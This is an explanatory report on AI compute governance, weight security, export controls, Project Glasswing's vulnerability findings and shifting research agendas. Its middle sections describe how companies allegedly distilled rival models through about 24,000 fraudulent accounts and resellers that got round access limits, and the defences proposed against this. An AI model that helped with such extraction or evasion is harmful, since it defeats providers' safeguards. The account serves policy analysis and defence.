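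The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still requires its own security to protect against insiders and recommends SL4 for the whole industry. SL4 is the first level designed to resist the standard operations of leading state hackers, so Anthropic was asking the industry for more than it promised to do alone. This is understandable for a company worried about its rivals, but if every company waits for the others, none will reach SL4.

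Outsiders know little about how secure the companies are. In her talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart says that no laboratory publicly states its security level and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out from SL2 upwards. This is one expert's account rather than an audit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. When thezvi wrote, the company had promised only to work towards regular reviews.

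Another RAND report looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. It concludes that a security regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Voluntary AI policies provide some of the requirements but little verification or enforcement. The threat seems to be growing. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' assets, including model weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

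### The export control on weights

The US government tried to control model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes it as the first export control on model weights. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explains that it applied to certain closed-weight models. By most accounts, a closed model was covered only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and was more advanced than the best open-weight model.

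The second condition made sense because a licence requirement achieves nothing if the foreign buyer can download an equally good model for free. But it also meant that the control would loosen every time open models improved. If an American company trained a closed model better than any open one, and open models matched it four months later, about their average lag in 2026, the company could then export its weights without a licence. A Chinese company could therefore weaken the American control by publishing a strong model.

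DeepSeek-V3 matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the compute. A regulator who compared models by training compute would therefore have ignored V3's release and kept restricting closed models that were no better. Comparing capabilities instead would have raised the same problems with benchmarks that led lawmakers to count FLOP in the first place.

A licensing requirement of this kind would have affected companies that wanted to put their weights in foreign data centres. It could not have stopped people from stealing weights, or foreign customers from using a model over the internet while its weights stayed in the United States.

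The control never had any effect. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it said that the rule "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distil a stronger model using only its answers, without stealing its weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

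Since early 2025, people had suspected DeepSeek of training its models on the answers of rival models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once.

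| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Examples of what it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordination of several tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation fairly credible, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic didn't release the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation and has long supported chip controls.

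If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which it pre-trained V3. But a small amount of good data can have a large effect in later training. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The team turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train an Alibaba model further.

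In September 2026 the U.S. National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

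In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both of those models came out. The list might refer to later updates of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 would still be too late for the stated period. The error doesn't show that the allegation is false, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

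The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. At RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating ten billion tokens would cost about $50,000. Even ten times that would add less than a tenth to DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek allegedly avoided the much larger cost of developing the models that produced the data. If the allegation is true, V3's low cost is weaker evidence of what an independent developer could achieve.

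Nobody has established how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering and better algorithms. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as an attack on the country's AI industry. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

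### Stopping distillation

Securing the weights doesn't stop distillation, because the copier uses only the model's outputs, which the company sells to every customer. RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways to steal a model, and its higher security levels limit how many questions one account can ask, but a network of 20,000 accounts can get around that limit.

The three agencies advised companies to look for accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum usage immediately, and to share what they find. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that a company could send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier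 AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The company sees nothing unusual in those people's accounts.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that prevents users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", but by mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation.

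The safeguards may already be partly working. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective protection against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. The same person thought the new limit on rented chips could push the release into 2027. This is one anonymous account of one late model, and AI companies often miss release dates for other reasons. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company claims, performs like models three to four times its size.

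Distillation requires chips to train the new model, and it usually passes on only some of the original's abilities. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once, so weight security would matter even if distillation were impossible to stop.

### How much priority weight security deserves

The simplest argument against spending heavily on weight security is that stolen weights soon lose their value. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a thief gains only a short lead over people who wait to download a comparable model for free. RAND's higher security levels are expensive and slow research. The highest, SL5, would require keeping weights on an isolated network except when they are serving customers. By the time a company finished this work, a model comparable to the one it was protecting might be freely available.

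In his essay for Forethought, Ord instead imagines that training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times more compute on each answer. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year. A saving of $100 million would shrink to $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost far more than training for anyone using the model as widely as its owner does.

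Under the same assumption, the chips that trained a model could run only a hundredth of the millions of copies that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated. Chinese developers already have too few chips to serve everyone who wants their models, so stolen weights would not remove their main limit.

Training compute did not level off in the way Ord imagined. Grok 4 reportedly took about twenty times as much compute as GPT-4, half of it for reinforcement learning. The results of that learning are stored in the weights, so anyone who stole them would get those results without having to do the training.

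The need for heavy inference compute also does little to stop a thief who wants only a few answers. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer costs five cents. Using 10,000 times as much compute to get a better answer would cost $500. Paying that much per answer would ruin a company with millions of customers, but a hacking group looking for one serious software flaw could easily afford it.

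The four-month lag is an average over many abilities, and the most dangerous ones may take longer to spread, as some cyber skills have. The lag is measured from a model's release, but a thief could take the weights before then. Theft could therefore end Heim and Pilz's critical period, the time for preparing defences, before it had properly begun. The lag could also grow if safeguards against distillation slow the companies that publish the best open models.

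How much security a model needs also depends on who is likely to steal it. By RAND's definitions, SL3 should be enough against criminals and disloyal employees, who might sell the weights or put them online. Only states could regularly defeat it. A state as capable as China can already train models close to the frontier, so theft would give it a few months' lead and whatever its researchers learned from the stolen model. SL3 therefore looks worthwhile for any model with dangerous abilities that no open model yet has. Whether SL4 or SL5 is worth its much greater cost depends mainly on how much harm a rival state could do by having the best model a few months early.

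## Preparing for dangerous capabilities that will spread

Even perfect security for model weights only delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, because other developers eventually train models with the same abilities. Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to use that delay to prepare. Other researchers later described what preparation could involve, and in 2026 Anthropic tried a version of it with a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws.

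### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides AI policy into two kinds. The first, which includes most existing measures, changes which models developers build or who can use them, for instance through safety training or limits on release. These measures get less practical as training gets cheaper. The second, adaptation, takes the spread of a capability as given and tries to reduce the harm. Heim, one of the co-authors, had done much to develop the case for compute governance.

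One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal documents and sell them to a foreign state. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' contact details difficult to find, and governments can make punishment more likely. Defence makes the attempt more likely to fail. For example, the company can let very few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after a successful theft. If the company keeps some false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be sure which to trust.

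Remedies for an attack on a power grid include backup power for hospitals and regular drills for restarting the grid. These work regardless of how the attacker got in or which AI model the attacker used.

Bernardi and colleagues use their examples only to illustrate the framework and don't claim that any particular measure is worthwhile. They also say that adaptation can be slow, as it requires identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Governments took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood, whereas open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

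### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability until that ability is widely available. Heim and Pilz's critical period starts later, when a leading developer discovers the ability. If testers can forecast an ability six months before any model has it, and open models gain it five months after the first model does, defenders have an adaptation buffer of eleven months, compared with a critical period of five.

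Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can track how fast the leaders are advancing by watching the largest clusters, because the best models of the day always need them. But stopping novices from hacking a power grid means restricting one particular ability, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Toner compares this with a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

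She proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers could keep the most capable models private for months or years, and researchers could get better at forecasting, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She admits this may not be enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

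### What regulators lose when capabilities spread

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, explains why compute rules deal badly with this situation. The rules assume what Kembery calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which a few well-known companies train powerful models on huge clusters that regulators can find. The "Proliferation" paradigm would replace this with small models, models that escape reporting rules, old models that users have improved, training spread over many owners' chips, and open weights.

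Regulators would then be unable to track who has a model, even though everyone can examine it once its weights are published. Enforcement would also get harder, because the rules would have to cover many more people in many more countries, and because old models stay relevant. Users can improve an old model with better prompts or a little extra training, so it may become dangerous even if it lags behind the best models. Kembery therefore prefers the image of a "high water mark" to that of a frontier.

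Kembery also claims that spread can't be reversed. Users had downloaded GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech, nearly 1,500 times before the site hosting it took it down, which did not delete their copies. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A similar order could not recall Kimi K3, because its weights are public.

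Kembery's forecast about small and open models has held up better than the one about training on strangers' chips. Small and open models have improved quickly, as Puri's figures on model size suggest. But Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered only 85 A100 chips when Kembery was writing, while a middling AI company might own 5,400. The best open models of 2026 still came from a handful of large companies, such as the Chinese firms Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Regulators could therefore often guess who would publish the next strong model, but those in America and Europe had little power over companies in China.

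### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Software security was the first serious test of the buffer. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws, and gave selected defenders access instead of releasing it publicly. Anthropic warned in the announcement that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

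Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. OpenAI later made a similar choice and gave only a small group access to its model Astra's strongest cyber functions.

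The partners and Anthropic quickly found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview also found a flaw, since fixed, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

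Repairs went far more slowly in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published running totals. Coopersmith (2026) recorded these totals in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and VulnCheck (2026) recorded them in the autumn in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*.

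| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The share of findings fixed makes the record look worse than it is, though VulnCheck, a security vendor, calls it a "staggering failure". By November Anthropic had made public only 7,349 of the findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, so the official count of repairs is probably too low. The table also seems to leave out the partners' own software.

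But there is a backlog. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, report it to the maintainers and wait for a repair, which took two weeks on average for serious flaws. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic later offered maintainers a scanner to run on their own projects, which moves the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. Curl is only one project, but its results fit poorly with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are genuine.

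Companies with paid engineers did much better. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, more than four times its 2025 rate of about 100 a month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday attributes the increase to AI tools in general, so Mythos Preview explains only some of it.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers rarely use most flaws. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200, or 0.2%, were on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The share for Anthropic's flaws was higher, at 0.45%, although VulnCheck uses a different list. If defenders repair a flaw first, attackers may also never get to use it.

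### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release these models without safeguards. Two days later Andrew Strait, a senior official at the UK's AISI, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders and could soon have similar cyber abilities (Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Five to seven months after the April announcement of Mythos Preview would be September to early November 2026.

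His estimate may be too short for Mythos Preview. XBOW, a security company, called the model a "significant step up over all existing models", and a lag measured on ordinary releases is a poor guide to an unusually large advance. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July.

Even seven months is short given the software industry's disclosure procedures. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after they find it, or about 45 days after the developer repairs it if the repair comes within those 90 days. If the developer finishes just before the deadline, users therefore have until about four and a half months after the discovery to install the repair. Many of the flaws in the table were still secret at that point.

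Other people also find the same flaws as defenders. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely, reported the same problem and now release fixes more often instead of batching them. If other defenders can find these flaws without Mythos Preview, some attackers probably can too.

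Publishing a software patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Google's researchers reported in November that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Users who are slow to install a patch are therefore in more danger after its release than before. Anthropic advises network operators to install updates faster and to use protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as multifactor authentication and full logs.

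Giving defenders early access to a model still seems worth copying. Firefox users are safer because Mozilla had the model before most attackers did. People who can check and repair code turned out to be the scarce resource, so funding for open-source maintainers matters at least as much as access to the model. Anthropic set aside $4 million for donations to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in free use of the model.

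### Biology, where repairs are slower

A software company can write one patch and send it to every user at almost no cost, but a vaccine against a new disease needs development, trials and factories, and then each person has to take it. This difference supports Heim and Pilz's doubts about defence in biology.

Preparation for biological attacks relies more on physical barriers. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and question or refuse the customer if they match. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms. Because it controls a material, it works even against someone using a model that anyone can download. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and a sequence unlike any known dangerous one may pass. Toner gives the screening rules in President Biden's since-revoked executive order as an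 example to build on.

Other measures don't depend on recognising the attacker. Toner, who says she is no expert on biosecurity, suggests vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, so scientists needn't know which one to expect. Stocks of protective equipment help against any disease that spreads through contact or the air. Better monitoring finds outbreaks while fewer people are ill. These measures take years to put in place, and Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

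The case for withholding or delaying models is stronger in biology, where defenders need more time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually and watches how people use the model at each stage. A developer can also offer access through its own servers and refuse some requests, but this blocks students and medical researchers too. It is often too late to delay specialised biological tools, since most of the potentially dangerous ones in the count described earlier are already open source.

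### The dispute over slowing the spread

Toner responds to people who think only strict and lasting nonproliferation can prevent catastrophic misuse. They would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and build safeguards into the models. She agrees that AI could make mass attacks much easier and that someone would attempt them, but she rejects their conclusion because restricting a fixed capability indefinitely would mean watching more and more people, with less and less success.

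The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar argument from the difficulty of nuclear nonproliferation, which took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and sometimes military force. Governments could enforce it at least partly because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. Training an AI model requires chips, but copying a finished one requires no comparable material, and its users can do it for free.

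Supporters of slowing the spread can reply that a temporary delay can still be useful. When Toner pressed advocates of nonproliferation, many turned out to want a delay of a year or two in open releases, protection against theft, and time for defenders to adapt, all of which she supports. The remaining disagreement is narrower: how much freedom to give up for a delay, and whether anyone will use the time well. The experience with Mythos Preview supports both sides. Mozilla used the time well, but many open-source maintainers didn't have enough staff to do so, and a few more months alone wouldn't have changed that.

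Another, more practical problem with limits on open release is that they bind only developers in the countries that adopt them. In 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, so an American rule would have done very little to delay the spread of cyber capabilities. An article in Lawfare says governments will probably need some kind of review before companies release models, but that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone safer. It also says a release rule would not address the risks from models that companies use only internally.

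Monitoring cloud customers raises privacy concerns. Kembery suggested letting people rent small amounts of computing power anonymously and asking for their identity, or the purpose of the work, only above a threshold. Authorities could close marketplaces that refuse to ask, as they close illegal drug markets online. Kembery thought that decentralised marketplaces might not yet add any real risk, and would set the threshold only after researchers had measured how much rented computing power helps malicious users. Customers who object to the checks could move to another marketplace, possibly in another country.

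### What compute policy can still do

Compute rules can help the buffer begin on time. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments can use reports of large training runs to see in advance where new abilities are likely to appear, and can then ask those developers for tests before release. Public funding of computing power could also help defenders. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, Anthropic's $100 million pays for at most 800 billion output tokens, and smaller projects without a sponsor have to buy their own.

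Control over chips can also limit how widely somebody misuses a model after its weights are public. A server with eight H100s costs about $14 an hour to rent at the price used earlier, so an attacker could rent one for a weekend for about $700 and look like an ordinary customer to the provider. Searching thousands of organisations' systems at once might take a thousand of these servers. Renting them would cost over $14,000 an hour, and they would draw about 10 megawatts. A cloud company would notice a rental that large, and an export rule could make it hard to gather the chips elsewhere.

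The limit applies only to misuse that needs that much computing power. The fraud and propaganda campaigns that Puri simulated need far less. A hacker looking for one flaw in a hospital's software, or a person asking how to grow a pathogen, needs a few good answers, which take very little computing power. Toner calls export controls "useless" for keeping eight chips out of somebody's basement.

Heim and Pilz had in mind tighter controls for abilities that defenders can't counter. Those controls would work only while training a model with such abilities still takes a large cluster and nobody has published its weights. Many specialised biology models can be trained without a large cluster, and their weights are already public.

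## How research agendas changed between 2021 and 2026

In 2021, Heim published a list of questions about AI and compute, most of them about hardware and how to measure its progress. Two years later, he told Wiblin that governments would have to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities. Since 2021, other researchers have published longer lists, usually called research agendas. Comparing the lists shows when a subject began to look worth studying, though some of the differences come from the writers' different purposes rather than from changes in the field.

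### What four lists ask

Heim's list is an appendix to his series of posts *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). He wrote that it was "not a research agenda or anything close to it", only things he had become curious about while working on the series. He marked four questions as more important: how much of the growth in training compute came from higher spending and how much from better chips, which new kinds of computer to watch, which measures of chip performance are most informative, and whether AI could speed up the design of AI chips.

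Heim's list included efficiency as something to measure. He suggested updating the figures Hernandez and Brown had published the year before and collecting similar data for another test. He also asked whether chips could be switched off remotely or built to self-destruct. His only question about theft was about the blueprints for a new computing technology, not a trained model.

In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Heim reported that people in AI governance broadly agreed on the aim of keeping compute away from less cautious developers, but not on policies for achieving it. In a footnote, he predicted harsher export rules for AI hardware, and the United States introduced controls a year later. He referred readers to a collection by Anderljung and Carlier for other governance questions, so a subject missing from his own list may still have been under discussion at the time.

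"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a February 2024 paper that Heim co-led, gave diffusion much more attention. Sastry and colleagues end it with eight research directions, and the first is what falling compute costs mean for policy. They suggest that control over compute may affect only the timing of access to a capability, who gains it and for what purpose. They ask how far this is true, how society could become more resilient, and whether the spread of a given capability would favour attackers or defenders. They don't say that the order of the directions reflects their importance.

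Another research direction is "regulatory flight", in which companies move to places with looser rules. The paper mentions black-market chips in smaller countries in this context. A further question is how long spending on training can keep growing. If past trends continue, training one leading system would cost about 2.2% of American GDP in 2032, similar to the yearly cost of the Apollo programme. Spending growth affects how long the performance effect can keep leaders ahead.

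In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024, revised 2025), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list 101 example questions for engineers and computer scientists, grouped by type but not ranked. They doubt that training compute is always a suitable measure of risk, and one of their questions is which properties of a system, if any, a law could use instead. Heim and Hooker, who had disagreed over thresholds, are among the paper's 33 authors, though co-authors did not have to endorse every part.

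Many of the questions about compute in these research agendas concern ways to check how others use it. For example, a government might want to confirm that a developer trained a model in the way it claims. In one proposed method, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during training, along with a record of how the training went. It also computes a hash of each snapshot, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. An inspector can then use a cluster that both sides trust to check whether the recorded training produces those weights. Training involves random choices, so a repeat may not match exactly. Nobody has worked out how to run the check efficiently for the largest models or how to build a cluster that rivals would trust.

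Reuel and colleagues also suggest a way to detect resold chips. An inspector would give a data centre a computing problem that its chips could solve by the deadline only if they were all in the same place. Unlike the timing method that IAPS studied, this test would show whether a large order had stayed together.

Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 questions for MIRI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect that AI systems much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built them soon. Their stated priority is therefore for governments to develop, and eventually use, an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development. They ask which chips governments would have to monitor after such a halt and, more basically, how viable compute governance is.

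Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about investing heavily in defensive technology, because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. They also conclude that only a halt is safe enough. Heim and Pilz had the same doubt about biology but still recommended preparing for the spread of most capabilities.

| Topic | Heim, 2021 | Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | Reuel and colleagues, July 2024 | Barnett and Scher, May 2025 |
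|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Absent | Absent from the eight directions | Listed | Not named in summary or contents |
| Efficiency trends | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chip tracking and smuggling | Absent | Listed | Listed | Listed (monitoring of chips) |
| Inference and cloud access | Absent | Listed (cloud) | Listed (recognising workloads) | Listed (inference costs and scaling) |
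| Weight security | Absent | Absent from the eight directions | Listed | Listed |
| Adaptation to spread | Absent | Listed | Absent, with AI-based defences declared out of scope | Listed (defensive technology) |
| International verification | Absent | Listed | Listed | Listed |

Efficiency is the only topic on all four lists. In 2021 it was a trend to measure, and by 2024 it was a reason to doubt that compute policy could last.

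The other rows need more care, since a list of 400 questions will cover more than a list of eight. Sastry and colleagues discuss both thresholds and the release of weights elsewhere in their paper. The most reliable comparison is between Heim's list and the two later papers he helped to write, though he had many co-authors on those.

### Plans that keep a limit on training runs

Some researchers responded to the same trends by proposing stricter control of training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide "pause button" that would block any training run above a set number of operations. One author is from the campaign group PauseAI. The plan combines chips that stop working at a fixed limit, a global register of who owns which chips, and quotas on chip production.

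Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better training methods would soon make a fixed compute limit out of date. They propose an expert panel that meets regularly and can change the limit quickly. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. It would also leave a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't want tests to trigger the pause directly, since no test can detect a danger that nobody has thought of.

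Letting a panel lower the limit is better than fixing a threshold, but the European Commission already has a similar power and had not used it by July 2026. The panel would also not know that it needed a lower limit until somebody had trained a more efficient model. A tenfold safety margin would last about two years if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, and about ten months at the 16-fold annual rate that Scher found for followers.

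The limit would also fall from 10^25 FLOP to 10^23 in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in about 20 months at the 16-fold rate. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler used, so the pause would have to cover university groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues could plausibly reply that a pause would slow efficiency gains too, because several of the most valuable methods help mainly in large runs. But Sanderson and colleagues found useful savings that work at any scale, and a pause on large runs would not stop research on those.

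The hardware for such a plan is also years away. Ansari compared 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most needed for an international treaty are the least developed. They include chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the chip. One design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across an H100. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and would gradually use up a licensed allowance of computation. Together they would occupy only about 0.5% of the chip.

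The larger difficulty is how long on-chip mechanisms would take to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take between 1.5 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP after those five and a half to eight years. The mechanisms would be ready in time to limit the frontier models of the 2030s, but most of today's capabilities would already have spread.

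Regulators can already monitor electricity use, but this too works best for large runs. BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model in Hooker's comparison, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. About 120 H100s would draw that much at the power per chip planned for Amazon's 2023 machine. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing.

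### Which explanations the dates support

Efficiency gains are the best explanation for the new interest in adaptation. Pilz and colleagues published their model of these gains in November 2023, and Sastry and colleagues cited it three months later in the first of their research directions. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and the change of US administration all came afterwards. But Heim and Pilz worked on both papers, so this sequence shows how the argument spread within a small group and is weaker evidence about other researchers.

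Efficiency gains alone don't explain the timing either. Hernandez and Brown had measured them by 2020, and Tucker and colleagues had described the access effect for data the same year. Heim knew the efficiency figures in 2021 and asked only for better ones. Something else probably made the spread of capabilities look urgent by 2023. GPT-4, Alpaca and Llama 2 all came out that year, but the agendas don't show whether these releases were the cause.

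Rivalry between the United States and China explains the questions about smuggling much better than efficiency does. Cheaper training makes each smuggled chip more useful, which is a reason to expect less from tracking chips. Heim's list, written a year before the first American chip controls, doesn't mention smuggling. Grunewald, Aird and Fist made their first estimates of smuggling in 2023. Both 2024 papers raise the illegal chip trade, and Reuel and colleagues cite those estimates.

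The interest in inference has a different origin, probably the release of reasoning models. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues asked whether a cloud company could tell inference from training. Eight months after OpenAI announced o1, Barnett and Scher asked what inference scaling implies.

Trump's return to office came too late to influence the lists of 2021 and 2024, apart from whatever Reuel and colleagues changed in their revision. It could have influenced Barnett and Scher, who wrote in May 2025 partly for American national-security officials and devoted one of their four scenarios to a government project to build advanced AI before other countries. But they took that scenario from earlier writing by Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and competition with China would explain it equally well. The change of administration ended the federal threshold but explains little of what researchers chose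 to study.

Better data also influenced research agendas. In 2021 Heim complained that developers rarely published how much compute they had used or what they had spent, and he considered this the field's main bottleneck. By 2024 Reuel and colleagues could cite published measurements of training compute and algorithmic progress, and they suggested studying how industries use AI next. Pilz and colleagues had also relied on such measurements, so the data probably helped researchers treat efficiency as a premise rather than a research question. Smuggling, by contrast, became a research question by early 2024, before detailed estimates appeared in 2025 and 2026.

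Funders' influence is harder to judge. In the paper by Reuel and colleagues, three authors acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and another acknowledges a grant from OpenAI, where several of Sastry's co-authors worked. These acknowledgements show who provided money, but not what the funders asked for or whether their interests changed before the research agendas did.

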